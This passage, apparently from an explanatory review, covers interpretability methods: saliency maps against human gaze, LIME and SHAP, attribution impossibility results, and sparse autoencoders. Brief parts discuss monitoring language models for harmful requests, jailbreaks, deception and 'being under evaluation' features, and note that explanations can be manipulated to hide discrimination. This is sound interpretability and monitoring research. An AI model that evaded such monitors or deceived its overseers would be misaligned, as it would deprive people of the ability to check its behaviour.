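Stefani and colleagues compared maps from all three architectures with recordings of where people looked. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a vision transformer and a Vision Mamba model on photographs of 200 bird species, on chest X-rays and on faces showing emotions. They did not use the gaze recordings in training. Twenty-five people without ornithological training had looked at the birds, one radiologist had read the X-rays, and 20 observers had viewed the faces without a set task.

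They turned each heat map and gaze map into a distribution that sums to 1, then compared the two using Jensen-Shannon similarity and correlation. Jensen-Shannon similarity runs from 0 to 1 and compares how the two maps spread their total over the image. Correlation is high when their peaks and troughs fall in the same places. The results below are for test images.

| Images | Model and map | Accuracy (%) | Jensen-Shannon similarity | Correlation |
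|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 84.5 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Birds | Transformer, LRP-based | 87.6 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Birds | Mamba, MambaLRP | 84.3 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 78.5 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 78.5 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| X-rays | Transformer, LRP-based | 81.3 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| X-rays | Mamba, MambaLRP | 63.6 | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| Faces | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 96.3 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
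| Faces | Transformer, LRP-based | 97.9 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Faces | Mamba, MambaLRP | 97.2 | 0.36 | −0.11 |

On X-rays, Mamba had the highest similarity to the radiologist's gaze, almost no correlation with it, and the lowest accuracy. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the map covers the right region but gives the wrong intensities within it. However, a nearly uniform map could also produce high similarity with almost no correlation. Suppose gaze over four areas of an image is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the map gives them 0.26, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.26. The similarity is 0.96 and the correlation is exactly zero, although the map gives almost no information about where to look. The results include no uniform or random map as a control, so we can't tell whether Mamba's similarity of 0.82 reflects good localisation or a map that spreads its weight widely. Stefani and colleagues describe the Mamba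 maps as highly localised, which is evidence against a nearly uniform map, but they base that description on a few example images.

The comparison also changes the explanation method as well as the architecture. Switching from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM, which weights feature maps by the class score they produce when used as masks, raised the similarity on X-rays from 0.55 to 0.74 for the same ResNet-50, a difference as large as many of those between architectures. The transformer maps come from a technique that combines attention tables with gradients and relevance and discards negative contributions, so they provide little evidence about AttnLRP. For Mamba, Stefani and colleagues describe a rule that holds the gate constant, the variant that scored 3.592 against 4.715 in Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' own test. If they implemented the rule as described, some of the poor agreement on birds and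 faces may come from the explanation method rather than the model.

Agreement with gaze measures how closely a map matches where a person looked. This is useful because a radiologist may find a closely matching map easier to check, and because a change in agreement between two sets of images can reveal an unstable method. Stefani and colleagues found such a change in the Mamba maps on X-rays, where similarity differed by 0.083 between training and test images, more than the usual variation from image to image. They suspect numerical problems in the propagation rule.

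Agreement with human gaze cannot show that a map is faithful, and neither can agreement with evidence that people have marked. When Stefani and colleagues froze most of the transformer's weights during training, similarity to gaze on X-rays rose from 0.48 to 0.65 while accuracy fell from 81 to 74 per cent. On faces, people looked mainly at the nose and the area around the eyes, whereas the maps for ResNet-50 emphasised the mouth and cheeks. A network can plausibly recognise a smile from the mouth, so this disagreement does not prove that the map or the model is bad.

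Maps that reveal the faults developers most want to find will often agree less with human gaze. In one of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' examples, MambaLRP highlighted a watermark in Chinese characters that had influenced the classification of a photograph. A person naming the object would have little reason to look at the watermark, so including it would lower the map's gaze score. Erasing the watermark and running the model again would test the map directly.

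## LIME and SHAP, which treat the model as a black box

Developers of relevance maps had to write new rules for each new architecture. LIME and SHAP seem to avoid that work because they need only a model's inputs and outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, presents this as an advantage because a method that works on any model can also explain future ones. The same code does run on a decision tree, a transformer or Mamba, but both methods depend on how a model responds to altered inputs, and two models that agree on every real input can respond to altered ones quite differently.

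### LIME's local surrogate

LIME approximates the model near a single input with a much simpler one. To explain a text classifier, it makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and asks the classifier for a prediction on each copy. It then fits a linear model, which has one coefficient per word, by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's output on the altered copy z, z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which words remain, and g(z′) is the linear model's estimate. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original grows. The analyst limits the number of words in the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

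The analyst also chooses the width σ, and no width is right for every model. With σ = 1, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and a copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. With σ = 2, the weights are 0.78 and 0.37, so distant copies have far more influence on the coefficients.

LIME can find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, which it did correctly for 94 per cent of unseen posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class, which confirmed the problem.

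Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits of LIME. Image patches cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint covers every patch. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it. LIME can still measure how badly its linear model fits, and the researchers suggest showing users that measurement.

### The Shapley value in a credit decision

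SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its players. In SHAP the players are the features, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output for this input and its output when it has no information about the input. The value for feature i is

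φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other features, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average effect over every order of adding the features.

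*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes the properties that make this rule attractive. The values add up to the whole gap, features that contribute equally get equal values, and a feature that never changes the output gets zero. This is the only rule that satisfies these three properties and a linearity condition.

Suppose a bank scores applicants with this invented formula:

score = 10 × income + 2 × income × history − 8 × missed payments

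Income is in tens of thousands of euros and credit history is in years. An applicant with an income of 4, a history of 5 and two missed payments scores 40 + 40 − 16 = 64. The bank requires 70, so it refuses the loan. The baseline is an average applicant with an income of 2, a history of 2 and no missed payments, who scores 28. The calculation needs the score for every combination of the two applicants' values.

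| Values taken from the applicant | Income | History | Missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| Income | 4 | 2 | 0 | 56 |
| History | 2 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Income, history | 4 | 5 | 0 | 80 |
| Income, missed payments | 4 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| History, missed payments | 2 | 5 | 2 | 24 |
| All three | 4 | 5 | 2 | 64 |

Adding income raises the score by 28 if it comes first, 40 after history, 28 after missed payments and 40 after both. The formula weights these four cases by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so income gets 34. The same procedure gives history 18 and missed payments −16. The three values add up to 36, the gap between 64 and 28.

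We can now compare the applicant with an average approved customer, who scores 100 with an income of 5, a history of 5 and no missed payments.

| Feature | Against the average applicant | Against the average approved customer |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +34 | −20 |
| History | +18 | 0 |
| Missed payments | −16 | −16 |
| Total | +36 | −36 |

The first column shows missed payments as the only factor that counted against the applicant, while the second shows income as the main reason for the refusal. Both columns are correct, and they use the same model, applicant and method. They differ because they use different baselines, so an explanation that omits its baseline is incomplete. Raising income from 4 to 5 would lift the score to 84 and secure the loan, so the −20 for income doesn't mean that a higher income would hurt.

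### Correlated features and the number of model runs

The credit example removed a feature by substituting a fixed value. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes two common alternatives, and the choice between them matters when features are correlated. The marginal version averages over values drawn from the data without regard to the other features. The conditional version averages only over values that are likely given the features already known.

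Suppose a simpler model computes 10 × income and ignores rent, but in the bank's records rent is always the same fraction of income. The applicant scores 40 and the average is 20. Under the marginal version, income gets all 20 points and rent gets none. Under the conditional version, knowing the rent reveals the income, so rent alone raises the expected score to 40, just as income alone does. Each feature therefore gets 10 points, although the model never uses rent. According to *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), conditional values are also very sensitive to sparse data and can be counterintuitive. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so it has to be estimated.

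The marginal version has a different weakness, which is that it runs the model on people who do not exist, such as someone with a high income and a very low rent. The training data does not determine what a model does with such a person. A bank could therefore replace its model with one of a different architecture that makes the same decision on every real applicant, and SHAP would run without modification but could produce different values.

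Each feature is either in or out of a group, so n features form 2ⁿ groups, and exact calculation soon becomes impossible as n grows. Three features need 8 scores, 20 need more than a million, and a text of 100 words needs about 10³⁰. Software therefore scores a sample of the groups and estimates the rest, which adds random error.

### When explanation methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. All but one thought different methods' raw scores could not be compared.

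Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. If one method's top three features are income, debt and age, in that order, and another's are income, age and history, they share two of the three, so feature agreement is 0.67. Only income holds the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.33. The researchers then compared LIME, a sampling version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, and four gradient-based methods on tables, text and images.

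The methods disagreed more on text than on tables. For a recurrent network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME's and KernelSHAP's rankings of image patches had a correlation of 0.90. But the correlation was only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels. (SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.) Sampling error is unlikely to explain the disagreements, because Krishna and colleagues generally increased the number of samples until the explanations settled.

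Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, for example, whereas SHAP measures the difference from a baseline. But users treat them as rival answers to one question and have no good way to choose. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the time it was on offer and gradient × input 7 per cent. Common reasons were that a method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it, or that its explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used some measure of faithfulness. The study's headline figure of 86 per cent without a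 principled approach refers to 12 of these 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. More agreement would make a developer's work less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that developers can also manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations to hide discrimination.

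### The impossibility theorem

People often use an attribution to predict what the model would do if a feature changed. A refused applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing.

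The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions, and users often trust them for that reason.

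Two models with one feature each show why the guarantee fails. An applicant has an income of 4, and the baseline income is 2. The first model's score rises steadily with income, from 30 at the baseline to 50 for the applicant. The second's rises from 30 to 60 at an income of 3, then falls by 10 points per unit, so it also gives the applicant 50. Completeness requires an attribution of +20 in both cases. But raising the applicant's income to 5 would increase the first model's score to 60 and reduce the second's to 40, so the attribution can't show whether more income would raise or lower the score.

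The general proof makes two assumptions. First, at least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple bends elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Bilodeau and colleagues can then construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution. Consider a test that uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours. Its specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and its sensitivity is its worst-case chance of correctly detecting the second. The theorem states that

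specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, and no such test can guarantee a better trade-off.

This result concerns the worst case, so attributions might still be informative for networks produced by ordinary training. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, varied one feature at a time and compared each network's response with what the attributions implied. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of the networks was a large transformer, so the experiments do not show how often attributions are misleading for current models.

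The theorem does not cover LIME, which samples near the input and is not complete in this sense. Nor does it rule out SHAP for linear models, or gradients for very small changes. It also leaves the most direct approach untouched, which is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose a model's output can change no faster than L times the change in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n runs within a range δ can detect an effect of size ε with probability

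1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect the effect 92 per cent of the time. For ten features changed together, the number of runs rises to roughly 20,000. That is affordable for a small credit model but expensive for a large language model.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

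### Why an odd explanation does not overturn a decision

Even an accurate account of the model's local behaviour may not help a person who believes a decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider explanations that conflict with common sense. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval, and the applicant objects that a larger loan should lower that chance. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the applicant is right and that LIME's linear model fits well. They prove that the bank's model must then estimate the wrong probability somewhere near the applicant, but its estimate for the applicant may still be exactly right. Since most models are wrong somewhere, the bank has little reason to reverse its decision.

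Counterfactuals and Anchors do slightly better. A counterfactual is a similar case that would have received the other decision, and an Anchor is a set of feature values that nearly always leads to the same decision. Either can show that the model makes a wrong decision in some similar case, but not that it made one in this case. The theorems do not cover SHAP, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue in a footnote that one variant of Shapley values is even weaker, because it relies on the model's output for people very unlike the applicant.

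Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision by the bank's own standards. The first is a factual error in the applicant's record that changes the decision once corrected. The second is relevant information that the model never considered, such as a student's drafts when a detector has flagged their work as cheating. The third is disagreement among equally good models. If the bank's training process produces ten such models and three would approve the loan, then at least three of the ten are wrong about this applicant, whichever answer is correct. LIME and SHAP supply none of this evidence, although Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU data protection law already gives people some rights to it.

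The argument concerns one use of explanations. The discovery about the word "Posting", made with LIME, was valuable even though it didn't show that any particular post was misclassified. A developer looking for faults can start from a sign that something is wrong nearby, but an applicant needs evidence about a single decision.

### Tokens as features, and answers that vary

To apply these methods to a language model, an analyst treats tokens, sentences or facts in the prompt as features. SHAP needs a number for each group of features, but the model returns text. Naudot and colleagues obtained one by removing some of the symptoms from a medical question, asking the model again, and measuring how similar the new answer was to the original. The explanation therefore depends partly on the similarity measure. The baseline is the question with all symptoms removed, which the model still answers.

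Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This can break the rule that Shapley values add up to the difference between the score with the full prompt and the score with all the facts removed. Suppose a prompt contains facts A and B, and the similarity scores are 0.1 with neither, 0.4 with B alone and 1.0 with both. The score with A alone is used twice, once to calculate each fact's value. If it is 0.6 both times, A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.35, which add up to the required 0.9. If the model is run again for B's calculation and the score is 0.5, B gets 0.40 and the total is 0.95.

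Naudot and colleagues restore the rule by storing the first answer to each prompt and reusing it. This also cuts the number of model runs, from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten features, but it can make the model seem more predictable than it is. Averaging several answers reflects the model's behaviour more accurately, although the values may still not add up exactly and every extra answer requires another run. Each run takes more computation for models that write long reasoning before they answer. A faster version considers only a few neighbouring features at a time. In tests on GPT-4.1 mini, its running time grew roughly in line with the number of features instead of exponentially, but it does not preserve two of Shapley's guarantees.

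Deleting words causes further problems. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) cites evidence that removing a comma can change a language model's output, and that a damaged prompt can make it refuse to answer. LIME or SHAP may then attribute to a word an effect that came from the damage to the text. The paper also reports that models may keep predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses it has been deleted. In that case the model is filling the gap from what it learned in training, which no score for the words in the prompt can represent.

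*Shapley in Context* (2026) is more favourable, arguing that Shapley values with a fixed baseline are reliable for language models that read financial text, because they preserve principles that match financial intuition and allow fair comparisons between features and between models. The impossibility theorem does not directly contradict this, since it concerns features that can take more than a few values, and a word is either present or absent. But the principles govern how the method divides a change in output once the analyst has decided how to represent a missing word, and they cannot show that the model treats the shortened text as it treats ordinary text.

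### Six techniques on five text classifiers

Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, tested LIME and SHAP alongside four techniques that use a model's internals. They applied them to five transformers that classify text but do not generate it, ranging in size from TinyBERT, with 14.5 million parameters, to the far larger DeBERTa-xlarge. The table below shows the results for film reviews, with TinyBERT's score first in each cell and DeBERTa-xlarge's second.

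| Technique | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Change under small edits (lower is better) | Consistency (higher is better) | Contrast between classes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.877, 0.969 | 0.006, 0.009 | 0.967, 0.990 | 0.707, 0.577 |
| SHAP | 0.414, 0.663 | 0.036, 0.214 | 0.900, 0.978 | 0.645, 0.545 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.643, 0.198 | 0.321, 0.912 | 0.942, 0.989 | 0.772, 0.937 |
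| Gradient × input | 0.078, 0.313 | 0.111, 0.301 | 0.934, 0.980 | 0.749, 0.394 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.144, 0.650 | 0.024, 0.037 | −0.959, −0.975 | 0.569, 0.364 |
| Attention weights | 0.166, 0.065 | 0.002, 0.007 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.155, 0.038 |

Mersha and colleagues conclude that LIME performed best overall. The table supports this only for the properties they measured, and none of the four columns tests faithfulness. The first compares explanations with the words that three machine-learning experts marked in 100 texts, so it measures plausibility. The second averages raw changes in the scores, which favours any technique whose scores are small to begin with. For the third, they trained pairs of models from different random starting points and checked whether explanations differed most where attention weights differed most. This test compares attention weights with themselves, so they were bound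 to do well on it.

The figures are more useful for testing whether black-box methods are unaffected by a change of model. Small edits changed SHAP's explanations about six times as much on the largest model as on the smallest. On a second dataset, of tweets, LIME's agreement with people was 0.47 for BERT-base, below SHAP's 0.57. For BERT-large, a bigger version of the same design, LIME scored 0.80 and SHAP 0.60. The two methods swapped rank, although neither reads anything inside the model and the architecture had hardly changed.

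## Sparse autoencoders in large language models

LIME and SHAP score the words that go into a language model, but they do not show what happens between the prompt and the answer. Sparse autoencoders analyze the model's activations between those two points. Researchers have trained them on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Later tests suggest that they are unlikely to produce the complete list of a model's concepts that many had hoped for, but researchers have used individual features to find real faults in models and data.

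### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron here is one number in a layer's activations. The simplest plan would be to label each neuron with what it responds to. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested this plan on 100 randomly chosen neurons from an ordinary transformer. A language model read the passages that activated a neuron most strongly, wrote a description, and then used only that description to judge which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

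Superposition is the usual explanation for why a single neuron responds to several concepts. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) summarises the idea. A model represents each concept as a direction, a pattern across many neurons, and fits in more concepts than it has neurons by letting these patterns overlap. In an invented layer with two neurons, French text might produce the activations (1, 0), program code (0, 1) and legal language (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to both French and legal language. The overlap does little harm when few concepts occur together, but (0.7, 0.7) could also come from a mixture of French and code.

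### Reconstruction against sparsity

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one learned direction d per feature, so that x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise the average of

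‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on active features. The developer sets λ, which determines how much the penalty counts relative to the error. Suppose the invented layer has a third neuron that responds only to poetry, and a text produces the activations (0.7, 0.7, 0.1).

| Active features | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss at λ = 0.05 | Loss at λ = 0.2 |
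|---|---|---|---|---|
| French 0.7, code 0.7, poetry 0.1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| Legal 1.0, poetry 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.055 | 0.22 |
| Legal 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.060 | 0.21 |

The best solution keeps the trace of poetry at the lower penalty but drops it at the higher one, even though the trace was present. At both settings, the penalty favours legal language over the mixture of French and code, because one feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. This preference assumes that few concepts are active at once, so it would wrongly select legal language for a program with French comments.

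Real dictionaries are far larger. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a layer of 2,304 activations. Newer designs such as TopK drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features. As with neurons, a language model usually writes the labels, and the interpretability score measures how well a label predicts which new passages activate the feature. Early results were encouraging. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the learned features consistently outscored the baselines.

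### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. "Math" may become "algebra" and "geometry", and in one autoencoder Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". An analyst can still recognise both features, so splitting need not be misleading.

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied a Gemma 2 2B feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but stayed at zero on "short", for which the dictionary had a separate feature. Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than switching off any other feature. This effect disappeared when they removed the part of the "short" feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, so the specific feature was carrying the first-letter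 information in place of the general one.

The training objective favours absorption because it penalises the total strength of the active features. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, each of length 1. Two separate features represent the word "short" with strengths of 1 and 1, a total of 2, while a single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs it equally well with a strength of 1.41. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss whenever one concept always implies another, and they found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. A feature labelled "deception" could therefore stay at zero on some kinds of deception, and reading the passages that activate it most would not reveal the gap.

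### Repeating the training with another seed

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and text can learn different features if they start from different random weights, which a number called the seed determines. If a model had one true set of features and autoencoders found it, the seed would hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both saw the same text in the same order, and only the seed differed. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Only 42 per cent of features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000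 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared.

When nine autoencoders were trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had good labels, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, which scored 0.865. A clear label therefore doesn't indicate that a second analyst would find the same feature. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders with the older penalty on active features were more stable than TopK ones, which helps to explain why earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features a model truly uses. Anyone comparing features between a transformer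 and Mamba also has to allow for the differences between two dictionaries of the same model.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to examine which features fail to reappear. Features reappeared about 75 per cent of the time on average, but few were close to that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The average is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's lower figures because this study used a different model, a smaller dictionary and a matching rule based only on decoder directions. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable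 ones.

Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. Different sets of features can cover the same region, just as north-east and north-west can describe any position on a flat map that north and east can. Two auditors could therefore agree that an activation lies in a certain region and still report different features for it. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs and built new dictionaries from the most stable ones. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations about as well as a standard dictionary. An auditor can therefore improve reproducibility without an obvious loss, but has to train several autoencoders to do so.

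### Random models and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested autoencoders in the way Adebayo and colleagues had devised for heat maps. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the resulting activations and had a language model label the features. In many settings, the interpretability scores were close to those for the trained models, especially in the larger models, which had up to 6.9 billion parameters. A control in which every word received fresh random numbers scored near chance.

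A random network still passes on patterns in its input, so one of its features can respond to a single word and be labelled correctly. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not capture. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as features representing abstract concepts should, whereas in random models they responded to only one or a few. A high average score therefore shows that the labels fit the features, but not that the features reflect anything the model learned.

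Korznikov and colleagues studied the problem in two other ways. First, they made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance. (Always predicting the average activation would explain 0 per cent, and a perfect reconstruction would explain 100 per cent.) Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

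Next, they trained autoencoders on real models while holding parts of the dictionary close to random. The best version required each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, this version scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts.

These near-ties are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they seem, because a direction limited to a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that was originally at right angles to it. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the dictionary could learn a great deal within the limit. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions, explained variance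 fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. They describe their results as a criticism of the standard measures rather than a verdict on autoencoders.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with linear probes

Sparse autoencoders can be tested on a practical task without settling which features are true. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Their baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer, fitted to labelled examples. They compared it with probes that used one or a few autoencoder features. They expected these to work better on unfamiliar data, because a few meaningful features should leave less room for accidental patterns. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, some with new jailbreaks (wording meant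 to get round a model's safeguards).

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new data, where 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one. Probes with a single feature did not fit even the training examples well. Probes with about 20 features fitted them but transferred less well than the linear probe, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap for single features. A linear probe on the reconstructed activations also scored up to 0.048 lower on the new data, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

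Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly here. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar results on a wide range of datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe how promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline, though they add that autoencoders may still be useful for other tasks. DeepMind's team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority afterwards. However, the linear probes had the advantage of labelled examples, which an investigator who does not yet know what is wrong would not have.

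### Where features have exposed faults

Smith and colleagues' own experiment is an example. In an early version, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. They corrected this and other differences in format before the final comparison, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults with simpler methods, which weakens the claim that autoencoders were needed.

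*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists earlier successes by other researchers, who used sparse autoencoders to remove bias from classifiers and to find misaligned features in a model that scores answers by human preference. It cautions that each studied a single example and that the baselines varied in rigour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes routine use of autoencoders in safety work. Staff pick a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, look for important active features, such as ones for distress or for being under evaluation, and use them to monitor other transcripts. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many about syntax, so Anthropic has experimented with averaging the model's activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. A language model judged the resulting features the better description of a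 turn 77 per cent of the time, but they were worse at identifying which of ten turns they came from.

An incomplete dictionary is enough for this kind of work, because the investigator can check each lead by other means. The question-mark feature led the team to a fault that anyone could confirm by reading the data, and the fault would have been real even if a dictionary trained with a second seed had lacked that feature. However, an incomplete dictionary cannot be used to establish that a model is not representing a concept. If no feature for deception is active, the model may not be representing deception, the dictionary may lack the feature, or a more specific feature may have absorbed it.

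### Natural language autoencoders

A dictionary can describe an activation only as a sum of its own entries. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of features with ordinary text. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V takes one activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor R receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average of

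‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The two copies first learn from another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which brings explained variance to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for texts that the reconstructor can use, and explained variance rises to 0.6–0.8. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so the method requires too much compute to use on every word of a long transcript.

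The verbaliser's texts have led to at least one finding that investigators could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The texts mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the model switched to it, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They searched the data and found translated English prompts paired with untranslated answers.

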